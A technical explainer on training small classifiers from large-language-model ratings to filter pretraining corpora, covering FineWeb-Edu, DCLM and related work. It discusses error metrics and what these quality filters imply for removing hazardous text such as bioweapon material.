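# Language-model-labelled quality classifiers for pretraining data, and what they teach about filtering out hazards

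## Two uses of one method: selecting good text and removing dangerous text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge from its pretraining corpus, a large body of text, mostly web pages, on which it first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers select this text from a larger collection. Since about 2023, a common way to do so has been to have a large language model rate a sample of pages, train a much smaller model to predict those ratings, and use the smaller model to rate the whole collection. Most developers have used this method to find text worth training on, but some now use it to remove dangerous text, such as text that could teach a model how to make a biological weapon.

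### Why nobody labels the whole corpus with a large model

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots dating back to 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) removed menus, non-English pages, repetitive text and duplicates from 96 of these snapshots and still had 15 trillion tokens. DCLM-Pool, a nearly uncleaned collection of what Common Crawl gathered before 2023, holds 240 trillion, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Models train on far less. For example, the main training mix in *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, has 5.9 trillion tokens.

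Simple rules can do the first cleaning with little compute, but a rule that counts punctuation marks cannot tell a chemistry lesson from a product listing. A large language model can, but it is slow. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI wanted to label 23.6 billion documents by topic and quality. Its labelling model, with 32 billion parameters, processed 1.4 documents per second on each graphics processor (GPU). At that rate the job would have taken about 4.7 million GPU-hours, or just over a year on the 512 GPUs the company used. The main pretraining run for the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* took a little under one million GPU-hours. The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough, but labelling the corpus this way would have taken several times as many GPU-hours as training a model of the labeller's size.

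Essential AI instead trained a model with half a billion parameters to reproduce the larger model's labels. It ran 50 times faster and finished in roughly a week, using about 90,000 GPU-hours. Shrinking the model accounted for only a 3.6-fold speedup. Most of the rest came from cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51.

*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's inexpensive Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens and is a filtered subset of FineWeb. At the same price per token, labelling all of FineWeb would cost around half a billion dollars.

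The gap is narrowing, at least for organisations with large clusters. *propella-1* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that records 18 properties of each document. Its developers ran it over about 500 million documents in three and a half hours, on 3,936 GPUs. At that rate, the same cluster would process Essential AI's 23.6 billion documents in about a week. How large a model can score the whole corpus therefore depends on budget, and the limit keeps changing.

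### The five steps

Whatever the sizes of the models, the procedure is much the same:

1. Developers write a rubric, a description of the text they want to find, usually with a scale of scores.
2. A large language model, the annotator model, applies the rubric to a sample of documents. Samples run from about a hundred thousand documents to about a hundred million.
3. Developers train a small, cheap model, the corpus classifier, to predict the annotator model's labels.
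4. The corpus classifier scores every document in the corpus.
5. Developers set a threshold, the score at which they keep or flag a document, and act on the result.

Developers can apply a classifier with a threshold to a corpus either to keep the documents they think most useful for training (a quality filter) or to find documents that teach dangerous capabilities (a hazard filter). Deep Ignorance, a 2025 project, used a hazard filter to remove text related to biological threats before training.

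*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a suite of English-French models, gives an ordinary example of the procedure. The developers asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to rate the quality of web documents and to add a short justification, a topic and a document type. They then trained a small classifier on the quality rating alone and ran it over their English and French web text. In step five, they used the scores both to drop documents and to set how much weight the remaining ones received in training.

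Errors can enter such a chain at two points. The annotator model may label documents in ways the developers did not intend, and the small corpus classifier may fail to reproduce the labels. Many projects test only for the second kind of error, since they treat the annotator's labels as the truth. Essential AI compared both models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 2,000 random documents, scoring agreement from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. The annotator averaged 0.74 and the classifier 0.71, but the gap varied widely across the twelve labels. On the label that marks pages garbled during text extraction, the annotator scored 0.74 and the classifier only 0.27, while on technical correctness the classifier scored higher, at 0.72 against 0.52. A small classifier can learn most of a rubric and hardly learn one part of it, so anyone who relies on a particular label has to test it separately.

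### From trusted sources to written rubrics

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes the first widely copied quality classifier, which filtered Common Crawl pages by their similarity to sources the developers already trusted. It used no annotator model or rubric. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The negative examples were ordinary Common Crawl pages. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learned to distinguish the two groups by the words they contained. Filtering and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens.

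Others soon rebuilt OpenAI's filter. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used fastText, a linear classifier that works from words and short word sequences and needs very little compute, with pages popular on Reddit as the positive examples. Like OpenAI's filter, it had a partly random cut-off, so some low-scoring pages survived, and a single setting controlled how strict it was. The loosest setting listed kept 59% of documents and the strictest 6%. *The Pile* used one that kept 24%, because that produced a corpus of the size needed. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) used a similar classifier to build a series of training sets, discarding from 41% to 93% of the documents.

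A classifier of this kind learns what counts as quality only from its examples. Text scores well if it resembles Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users liked, whatever its other merits. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and applied it to American school newspapers to study whose writing it favoured.

Language-model ratings let researchers put the definition into words. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted code that would teach a beginner. They asked GPT-4 to judge the educational value of about 100,000 code samples, then trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to extend the judgments to a collection of more than 35 million. A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered code levelled off at 12.19% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. A model of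 the same size trained on the filtered code reached 17.68% in well under half as many training steps.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta experimented with both approaches. It trained a fastText classifier to recognise text that Wikipedia would cite, and a more compute-intensive classifier on Llama 2's judgements of whether text met Meta's written quality requirements. FineWeb-Edu then made the rubric-based method public at the scale of the whole web. The older approach remains in use. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) built a strong filter using fastText and well-chosen positive examples, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) still describes classifiers trained on a trusted set as a cornerstone of data processing.

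A written rubric is useful for finding hazardous text because developers can usually describe the unusual kind of text they want to find, even when they have no existing collection of it to use as positive examples.

### Counting the errors

The few measures we need to compare filters all come from the same four counts. In the invented example below, a corpus of 1,000 documents contains 100 that truly belong to the target class, the kind of document the classifier should find.

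| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other documents | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all documents that truly belong to the target class: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that truly belong to it: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- Recall is the share of target documents that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
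- The false positive rate is the share of non-target documents that the classifier flags by mistake: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

A quality filter flags good text to keep, while a hazard filter flags dangerous text to remove.

Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so they stay the same if the mix of documents changes. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the mix, and so does F1, which is calculated from precision and recall. On a test set of 500 target documents and 500 others, the same classifier, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, flags 400 correctly and 25 by mistake. Precision rises to 94% and F1 to 0.86.

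This affects how we should read published scores. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* has an F1 of 90.4% on a test set in which nearly a third of the documents came from the trusted sources. The classifier in *Gaperon* has an F1 of 75.11% on a different task. We cannot conclude from these scores that the first classifier is better, or predict the precision of either on a random sample of the web.

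### Where the two tasks part

A quality filter keeps a sizeable top-scoring share of the corpus. DCLM keeps the top 10% of documents that reach its classifier, and FineWeb-Edu keeps a little under a tenth of FineWeb's tokens. Many good pages are lost, but this does limited harm because the web holds many other explanations of photosynthesis or long division. Developers can therefore move the threshold to suit their budget, as *The Pile* did.

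They may not even need the filter. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, models with at least 330 million parameters did better, given enough training, on an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens than on any of five filtered subsets. The pool was tiny and the models passed over it many times, so the result may not hold for trillions of tokens. Still, it suggests that mistakes in quality filtering mostly make training less efficient, which more computation can make up for.

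Developers want hazard filtering because knowledge is hard to remove from a model after training. Methods that suppress it often leave it recoverable with a modest amount of further training, which anyone can do if the model's weights are public.

A hazard filter targets a tiny class of text that gives real help with, say, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of this text is also dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm, so the dangerous pages resemble many useful ones. A page that slips through may still teach the model, and similar pages add to the risk because they are more chances to learn the same thing. Li and colleagues, who built a corpus meant to exclude everything taught after fifth grade, added a final pass to remove documents with tell-tale advanced terms, partly because earlier research had found that models can pick up facts from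 sparse occurrences.

A filter that catches nearly all of a rare class can also flag a great deal of other text. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, and Essential AI tested how well different filters could recover pages from 42 known mathematics sites. A basic fastText classifier found 74.6% of them while flagging 3.8% of the crawl. With a lower threshold it found 98.5%, but it then flagged 47.9% of the crawl. Essential AI's own small classifier, built with the five-step method, found 97.6% while flagging only 0.52%. This is encouraging for the method, although the fastText baseline was deliberately simple and mathematics is easy to recognise. Dangerous biology is likely to be harder to separate from the ordinary biology around it.

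A filter can achieve high recall by discarding a lot of harmless text, as Li and colleagues' pipeline did. On a test set of graded reading material, it let through none of the text above fifth-grade level, but it also discarded about 65% of the elementary-school text they wanted. They call the design precision-first because they treat the text they keep as the target. If the target is instead the text they remove, the same filter is recall-first. On a second test set, 2.48% of the advanced passages got through, though only three of the 6,000 contained concepts that were out of bounds. The remaining 88 billion tokens were enough for a 5-billion-parameter research model. A developer of a general-purpose model, who needs trillions of tokens and wants the model to know ordinary biology, could hardly accept losing two-thirds of the harmless text.

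## Turning a large model's ratings into a small classifier: FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu applies the five steps to 15 trillion tokens of web text. Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released nearly every part of it, including the rubric, the annotator model's ratings, the corpus classifier and the filtered text. Other projects have since reused the rubric almost word for word.

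### The rubric

The annotator model was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. It rated about 460,000 random pages from a single 2024 snapshot of FineWeb, giving each an educational score from 0 to 5. The rubric asks how useful a page would be for teaching primary-school and grade-school pupils, and it awards points one at a time:

- The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, even if the page also carries advertisements.
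- The second is for a page that touches on educational matters but is superficial, disorganised or mixed with other material.
- The third is for a coherent page that introduces key concepts from school curricula. It may be incomplete, or too hard in places for grade-school pupils.
- The fourth is for something like a textbook chapter or tutorial, clearly written, with little irrelevant material and nothing too advanced for grade school.
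- The fifth is for a page that is outstanding for teaching at this level, with detailed reasoning and an easy style.

Llama had to justify its rating in up to 100 words before giving the total. Penedo and colleagues also tried having the model pick one of several fixed categories, but the additive version worked best. They think it helped that the model could assess each criterion in turn and build up the score. The criteria work more like successive levels than independent checks, though. The second describes a page mostly by its faults, and a page that earns the third point would normally be free of them.

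The designers chose school level to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. They did not want to exclude all advanced material, and Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer technical report on the project, explains that a threshold of 3 let some through. Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, the dataset's page, shows examples of what the classifier kept. A conference abstract on how gamma-ray bursts can blow holes in the gas of spiral galaxies scored 2.77, which rounds to 3. A page about predicting a baby's sex from a Chinese pregnancy calendar scored higher, at 3.13. The rubric covers whether a page would be useful for teaching but has no criterion for whether it is true.

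The same team later tested the choice of level on *FinePDFs* (2025), Hugging Face's corpus of PDF files. They wrote a second educational rubric that reserved its top score for expert knowledge and sophisticated analysis. They labelled about 300,000 samples with each rubric, trained a classifier on each set of labels, and compared language models trained on the filtered text. To their surprise, the old school-level rubric did best. Filtering with the expert-level rubric was barely distinguishable from no filtering, and stricter cut-offs made it worse. The team suggested that this was because none of their tests required graduate-level knowledge. If so, the experiment shows which rubric suits those tests, and a developer who cared about expert knowledge might find the opposite.

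### From ratings to a classifier

Llama's ratings covered only a tiny part of FineWeb. To extend them to the rest, Penedo and colleagues used Snowflake Arctic Embed, an embedding model. Such a model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On top of it they put a linear regression with a single output:

score(x) = w · e(x) + b

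Here e(x) is the embedding of page x, w is a list with one weight for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. Training adjusted only w and b, not the embedding model.

Training this way takes very little compute, but it also limits what the classifier can learn. If the embedding model gives two pages nearly the same numbers, no ordinary choice of weights will give them very different scores. Embeddings evidently carry a good deal of information about whether a page is educational, but they may carry much less about whether a page on a pathogen would help someone grow it. Anyone building a hazard filter this way would have to test that first.

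The team trained the regression on 410,000 ratings for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and kept the saved version with the highest F1 score on the remaining 50,000 pages. The published F1 score comes from those same pages, so it may be slightly too high, although the effect is probably small with so few weights to train. They rounded each page's score to a whole number from 0 to 5, so a threshold of 3 means a raw score of about 2.5 or more.

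### What an F1 score of 82% permits

With the threshold at 3, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%, but the detailed counts are worse. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the documentation page for the released model, compares the classifier's scores with Llama's on 46,867 held-out pages. Llama gave 4,339 of these pages a score of 3 or more. The classifier kept 2,679 of them and missed 1,660, and it also kept 834 pages that Llama had scored lower. Recall is therefore 62%, lower than the four in five that an F1 of 82% might suggest. Precision is 76%, and F1 calculated from these counts is 68%.

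The gap probably arises because the published figure is an average. The classifier's F1 score on the opposite task, finding the pages that score below 3, is 97%. That task is much easier because such pages make up 91% of the sample. The mean of the two F1 scores is just under 83%, close to the published 82%. Averaging over classes is common, but it can hide a weak result on the rarer class. A hazard filter that flagged nothing would still score about 50% by this measure.

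The classifier matched Llama's score on 71% of pages and came within one point on 99%. The next table, calculated from Hugging Face's counts, shows how the threshold divided the pages at each of Llama's scores.

| Llama's score | Share of held-out pages | Share of these that the classifier kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 56.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 87.4% |
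| 5 | 0.3% | 85.6% |

The classifier kept 834 pages that Llama had scored below 3. Llama had given 764 of them a score of 2 and none a score of 0. Most of the 1,660 pages that the classifier missed were also borderline, as Llama gave 1,473 of them a 3 and the classifier gave them a 2. Hugging Face attributes the errors mostly to noise in Llama's ratings.

This is good enough for a quality filter, because a page that deserves a 2 is only a little less useful than one that deserves a 3, and the pages that got through still amount to more than a trillion tokens. The same numbers would be alarming in a hazard filter, because the classifier missed about one in eight of even the clearest examples of its target, the pages rated 4 or 5.

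The classifier was also poor at telling the best pages from the good ones. Of the 125 pages that Llama gave a 5, the classifier gave a 5 to one, a 4 to 21, a 3 to 85 and a 2 to 18. These pages made up only 0.3% of the sample, so scoring them correctly does little to reduce the average error that the regression minimises. At a threshold of 3 this does limited harm, because most of the best pages still pass. At a threshold of 4, the classifier would have found only a third of the pages that Llama scored 4 or 5.

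### The cost, the threshold and the gains

Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, or one GPU-hour per 2.5 billion tokens. Penedo and colleagues used far more compute to test their choices for FineWeb, training over 70 small models in an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours.

Hugging Face's example code for the classifier cuts long pages off at the embedding model's length limit. This saves computation, but text past the limit doesn't affect the score. PDFs tend to be longer, so the team scored the first 2,048 tokens of each one. If a PDF exceeded 10,000 characters, they also scored the last 2,048 tokens and took the higher score. Either shortcut is reasonable for judging a document's general quality, but a hazard filter that used one could miss a dangerous passage in the middle of a long, otherwise harmless file.

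To choose the threshold, Penedo and colleagues trained proxy models with 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each of text filtered at different thresholds. A threshold of 3 gave the best average score across their tests. Higher thresholds improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but Hugging Face reports that they clearly hurt scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. A threshold of 2 also did well and kept 5.4 trillion tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion in the main dataset, so the team released that version too.

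In a longer comparison, with the threshold at 3, the team trained models of the same size on 350 billion tokens. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing alone would give 25% on MMLU, so the margin over chance rose from 8 points to 12. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best open web corpus on this test, needed about 300 billion to reach a similar score.

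The average gain across all the tests was only about 2%, and Hugging Face noticed a slight decline on HellaSwag. The improvement was therefore greatest on tests that resemble the rubric's criteria. A rubric about school teaching picks out pages that help a model answer school science questions, which is useful but not very surprising.

The filter also changed which kinds of text the models predicted well. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on many kinds of writing. With FineWeb-Edu, it fell from 32.3 to 23.4 on research papers and from 12.7 to 10.2 on Wikipedia's biology articles, but rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts. The filtered corpus also has a smaller share of pages about business, entertainment and travel. The biology result matters for hazard filtering because a quality filter that favours science may also raise the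 share of dual-use text in the corpus. Developers who use both kinds of filter should therefore measure the hazard filter on the text that the quality filter lets through.

### Checking the annotator before trusting it

The error counts above measure how closely the classifier matches Llama's ratings, but not whether Llama applied the rubric as intended. Before settling on Llama 3, the team also tried two open Mixtral models from Mistral and a jury that combined the scores of all three models. They found Llama 3 alone the most reliable.

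For the PDF corpus, the team chose a newer annotator model by comparing several candidates' ratings with Claude Sonnet 4's on 10,000 samples. This check takes little effort and probably catches weak candidates, but it cannot reveal mistakes that Claude and the chosen model share.

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, present JQL, a method for filtering text in many languages. They wanted to know which models could apply the FineWeb-Edu rubric outside English, so they started by collecting human ratings. They took 511 pages from Hugging Face's labelled set, 100 for each score from 0 to 4 and 11 with a score of 5. Fifteen people with backgrounds in computer science, English, physics and mathematics rated the pages, three people to a page, with the FineWeb-Edu prompt as their instructions.

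In a pilot, some of the human raters partly misunderstood the task despite the written rubric, so Ali and colleagues added a training session. Even after that, at least two of the three raters agreed on only 78.5% of the pages. On a few pages the ratings differed by more than three points, and after reviewing these, the researchers concluded that their educational value was a matter of opinion. A classifier can't match every rater when the raters disagree, so some of the "errors" in any such filter are on pages that have no right rating.

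The researchers translated the 511 pages into 35 European languages and asked a range of models to rate them. They compared the models by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the pages. Choosing the best part of a corpus depends on this order. Suppose people give three pages scores of 1, 2 and 4, and a model gives them 2, 3 and 5. The order is identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but an F1 score calculated on exact scores would be zero because none of the scores match. This kind of F1 score also treats a one-point mistake the same as a four-point mistake.

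Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was the best at ranking pages but relatively poor at giving the exact score. The smallest candidate, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, did much worse than the rest. Ali and colleagues kept three annotator models, Gemma, a Mistral model and Llama 3.3 70B, and used them to label 14 million documents. For each annotator, they then trained a small classifier much as Penedo and colleagues had done, with a small network on top of a frozen embedding model. On average, these classifiers agreed with the human ranking slightly better than the large models that had supplied their labels, partly because they gave continuous scores instead of whole numbers, which leaves fewer ties.

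Classifiers trained on Gemma's labels gave the highest scores and those trained on Llama's the lowest, with Mistral's in between, but they ranked documents in much the same order, with correlations above 0.87. A rule such as "keep everything that scores at least 3" would therefore keep very different amounts of text depending on which model labelled the training data. In the PDF corpus, where both the annotator and the kind of document were different, a threshold of 1.5 on the school-level rubric removed 93.5% of the documents, about the same share as a threshold of 3 had removed from FineWeb.

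Ali and colleagues avoided the problem by setting thresholds as percentiles. They kept a document only if all three classifiers ranked it above a set percentile, the 60th in one setting and the 70th in another. In 13 languages, they compared the results with FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus that Hugging Face had filtered with simple rules. The looser setting kept 4.8% more tokens than those rules did and improved final test results by 4.6%. The stricter one kept 15.8% fewer tokens and improved results by 7.2%. The method also worked on Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which were not in the classifiers' training data. One weakness is that people rated only English pages, which the researchers then translated by machine. The study therefore shows that the models can judge translated English pages, which may differ from what people write in Basque or Maltese.

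A percentile threshold suits a developer who wants a certain amount of text. It is less useful for filtering out hazards, where the threshold must depend on what the documents contain rather than how much text it removes. Developers would therefore have to reset a hazard filter's threshold whenever they changed the annotator model.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025), which describes a 2-billion-parameter model from Tencent, used human checks throughout the labelling. Its developers wrote 10 criteria for quality and 11 for subject area, and had DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, apply them in batches. People reviewed a random sample of each batch, and the developers accepted the batch only if more than 95% of the model's labels matched the reviewers'. After several rounds of revision, they had about 600,000 labelled documents in English and Chinese, spread evenly over the subjects and quality levels.

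They used these to train a classifier based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The classifier reached over 95% accuracy on both tasks. A document passed if its average score across the 10 quality criteria was above 8.5. In a small experiment, training on 80 billion tokens of selected text gave better results than training on 100 billion tokens of raw text, with half as many training steps.

*Youtu-LLM*'s 95% bar is high compared with the 78.5% of pages on which a majority of JQL's trained raters agreed. Its criteria may leave less room for opinion, or its measure of agreement may be more lenient. Small checks are also imprecise. If reviewers agree with the model on 95 of 100 documents, the true rate for the batch could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

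Overall agreement is also the wrong test for a rare class. If one document in a hundred is hazardous, an annotator model that labels everything harmless agrees with the reviewers 99% of the time. The even spread of labels in *Youtu-LLM* reduces this problem, and a developer of a hazard filter could also set a separate minimum agreement rate for the hazardous class.

### What carries over, and what the design assumed

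Little in the procedure depends on education, so developers can reuse it for other targets by replacing the rubric. In JQL's design, the part trained for a particular task has less than 1% of the parameters, and computing the embeddings uses most of the compute needed to run the classifier. Developers can therefore embed the corpus once and run several classifiers on the same embeddings. Ali and colleagues suggest adult content, mathematical accuracy and code quality as further uses. A hazard classifier could be another, if the embeddings contain the right information.

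The FinePDFs team also used it to remove spam. Many PDFs in Common Crawl are keyword-stuffed files made to look like free copies of books. The team had written a rubric for instructions and question-and-answer text that gave spam a score of 0, and they used the resulting classifier to remove English documents that scored below 1. In their tests, this removed 13.8% of the documents.

Spam is common, however, and a few leftover spam files do little damage. FineWeb-Edu could also tolerate some errors, because educational value is a matter of degree and the misclassified pages were mostly close to the threshold, with nearly the same value as pages just across it. Some hazardous text also varies by degree, since a general account of a disease is less dangerous than a laboratory protocol. But scoring the protocol one point too low is a serious mistake, even though it hardly changes the classifier's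 average error.

The design also relied on a random sample containing many of the target pages. About 9% of the pages in Hugging Face's held-out set scored 3 or more, so the full sample of 460,000 would have contained roughly 43,000 such pages. If only one page in 10,000 had been a target, the same sample would have contained about 46.

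## Training a word-based classifier on chosen examples: DCLM

DCLM's developers trained a fastText classifier to distinguish documents they considered good examples from ordinary web pages, so they didn't need a rated sample. OpenAI had built the GPT-3 filter in much the same way, but DCLM's developers chose different examples and compared many alternatives. According to *DataComp-LM*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on the filtered text scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train, scored 66%.

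### How fastText turns words into a score

Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, presented fastText as a simple baseline that could compete with neural networks at a tiny fraction of the cost. It stores a list of numbers, or vector, for every word and usually for every pair of adjacent words. To classify a document, it looks up the vectors for all the words and pairs, averages them, and converts the average into a probability for each class:

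p = softmax(B · A · x)

Here x lists each word or pair's share of the document, A holds the vectors, and B holds the weights that connect the averaged vector to the classes. The softmax function makes the results positive and scales them to add up to 1. Training adjusts both A and B, so fastText learns its vectors from the labelled examples, whereas FineWeb-Edu's classifier uses an embedding model that somebody else trained.

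With only two classes, the formula reduces to something simpler. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that the vectors never need more dimensions than there are classes. Since two probabilities must add up to 1, a single weight w for each word or pair is enough:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the average of all the weights w in the document

A fastText quality filter is therefore equivalent to a very long list of words and word pairs, each with a weight. The weights below are invented.

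| Text | Weights of words | Weights of pairs | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| because light bends | because +4, light +1, bends +2 | because light +2, light bends +1 | +2 | 0.88 |
| buy light bulbs | buy −6, light +1, bulbs −2 | buy light −1, light bulbs −2 | −2 | 0.12 |

The word "light" has the same weight in both texts, although it means something different in each. The classifier's only information about context comes from pairs of adjacent words.

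The averaging can also hide a short hazardous passage in a long document. Suppose a dangerous passage makes up 2% of a document and has an average weight of +5, while the rest averages −1. The passage would score 0.99 on its own, but the whole document scores 0.29, barely above the 0.27 it would score without the passage. Developers can avoid this by splitting documents into pieces and scoring each one.

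fastText has these limits, but it needs very little compute. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ultra-FineWeb* that it can score 15 trillion tokens in about 1,000 hours on one machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU, compared with 6,000 GPU-hours for FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

### What DCLM used as examples

DCLM trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative. Some of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly model-written instructions and answers for training chat assistants. The rest were highly rated posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negatives were a random sample of web text that had already passed rule-based cleaning.

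Documents were labelled only by where they came from, and some of the "negative" web pages were surely good. No language model rated web pages for this filter, though models wrote many of the positive examples. The classifier learns how much more typical a text is of the positives than of the ordinary web, which is in effect a likelihood ratio. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these positives are mainly instructions, questions and answers, so the filter favours that style over the prose of books and encyclopedias.

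Keeping the top 10% of documents left 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the original pool, because rules and deduplication had already removed most of the pool. The DCLM team cautions on the dataset's page that models trained on this corpus do less well on code and mathematics. Deep Ignorance later used text from the same corpus for pretraining, so its hazard filter ran on pages that a quality filter had already selected for resembling clear answers.

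### The comparison with other filters

DCLM fixes the model and the training recipe, so differences in test results come from the data. To compare filters, the developers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each. They measured performance with Core, an average score over 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

| Filter | What it keeps | Core |
|---|---|---|
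| None beyond rules and deduplication | All the remaining text | 27.5 |
| PageRank | The 20% of pages that rank highest by links from other pages | 26.1 |
| Semantic deduplication | Pages that do not repeat the content of others | 27.1 |
| Embedding classifier | Pages that a linear classifier selects from their embeddings | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model judges helpful when asked | 28.6 |
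| Perplexity | Pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages whose actual words are usually among the small model's likely choices | 29.2 |
| fastText | Pages that resemble OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did worse than no filter. The perplexity and top-k methods both used a 154-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, so they too favoured text resembling trusted sources. FastText beat the top-k method by only one point, and the developers acknowledge that they could not properly measure how much results vary between runs, so the order of the best few filters is uncertain. Still, the result shows that a classifier that needs very little compute can do at least as well as asking a language model about each page.

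A filter based on embeddings can work about as well as a word-based one. *Luxical* (2025), which presents a fast embedding model from the company DatologyAI, compared DCLM's fastText filter with FineWeb-Edu's embedding-based classifier on the same 600 billion tokens of FineWeb. Each filter selected 60 billion tokens, and the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each selection. The two models had similar average scores and the same MMLU score, 36.4%, while the model trained on unfiltered text did substantially worse. FastText processed text about twelve times as fast, even though the FineWeb-Edu classifier ran on a GPU.

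This makes DCLM's own comparison with FineWeb-Edu harder to interpret. After training on about 280 billion tokens, DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on MMLU, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. The two datasets also differ in how their developers extracted, cleaned and deduplicated the text, and those differences may account for much of the gap.

### How much the examples matter

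The developers then kept fastText and changed the positive examples or the threshold. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens.

| Positive examples | Share of documents kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
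| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |

Changing only the positive examples changed the Core score by more than six points. The MMLU scores are less informative, because several are no better than the 25% expected from guessing. With about twice as much training, changing the details of the filter raised MMLU from 35% to 44% at 7 billion parameters, or from 10 to 19 points above guessing.

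Wikipedia, a source people trust, provided worse positive examples for the classifier than forum answers and synthetic instructions did. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources directly to the training data improved models trained on weaker web corpora, but it lowered the Core score of a small model trained on DCLM's filtered text from 31.1 to 29.9. The developers also found that human judgments of quality were little help in identifying good training data. One plausible reason is that people judge a page on its own, while its value for training depends on what a model can learn from it alongside the rest of the data.

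Human judgment is much harder to replace in a hazard filter than in a quality filter. A developer can discover by experiment that odd-looking text improves a model, but it takes an expert to decide whether a protocol would help someone make a weapon.

DCLM's developers had a different guide, namely test scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that they arrived at OpenHermes and ELI5 by trying candidate examples and checking the results on benchmarks. Its own method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), makes the target explicit:

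1. An embedding model converts benchmark training questions and 10 million web documents into vectors.
2. Each question ranks the documents by similarity, and each document receives its best rank from any question.
3. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of these documents, and then scores the whole corpus.

Models trained on the resulting data needed about half the compute to match models trained on DCLM's filtered text. When the researchers chose documents using 39 other benchmarks, the models still did at least as well as the baselines on the original ten tests. The best share of text to keep grew with the size of the training run, from the top 3% for small runs to the top 30% for large ones.

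A filter that selects text using test-like questions might raise scores by finding the test's answers. DCLM checked for this by removing passages that overlapped with MMLU's questions and retraining the model. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so copied questions do not explain the filter's gain. The selected text's resemblance to the test may still explain part of it.

### Testing the examples before using them

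DCLM's way of choosing positives takes a lot of compute, since each candidate set requires a new classifier, a new corpus and a new language model. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models meant to run on phones and similar devices, takes a shortcut by first testing whether the candidate examples themselves improve a language model, then using only those that do as positives.

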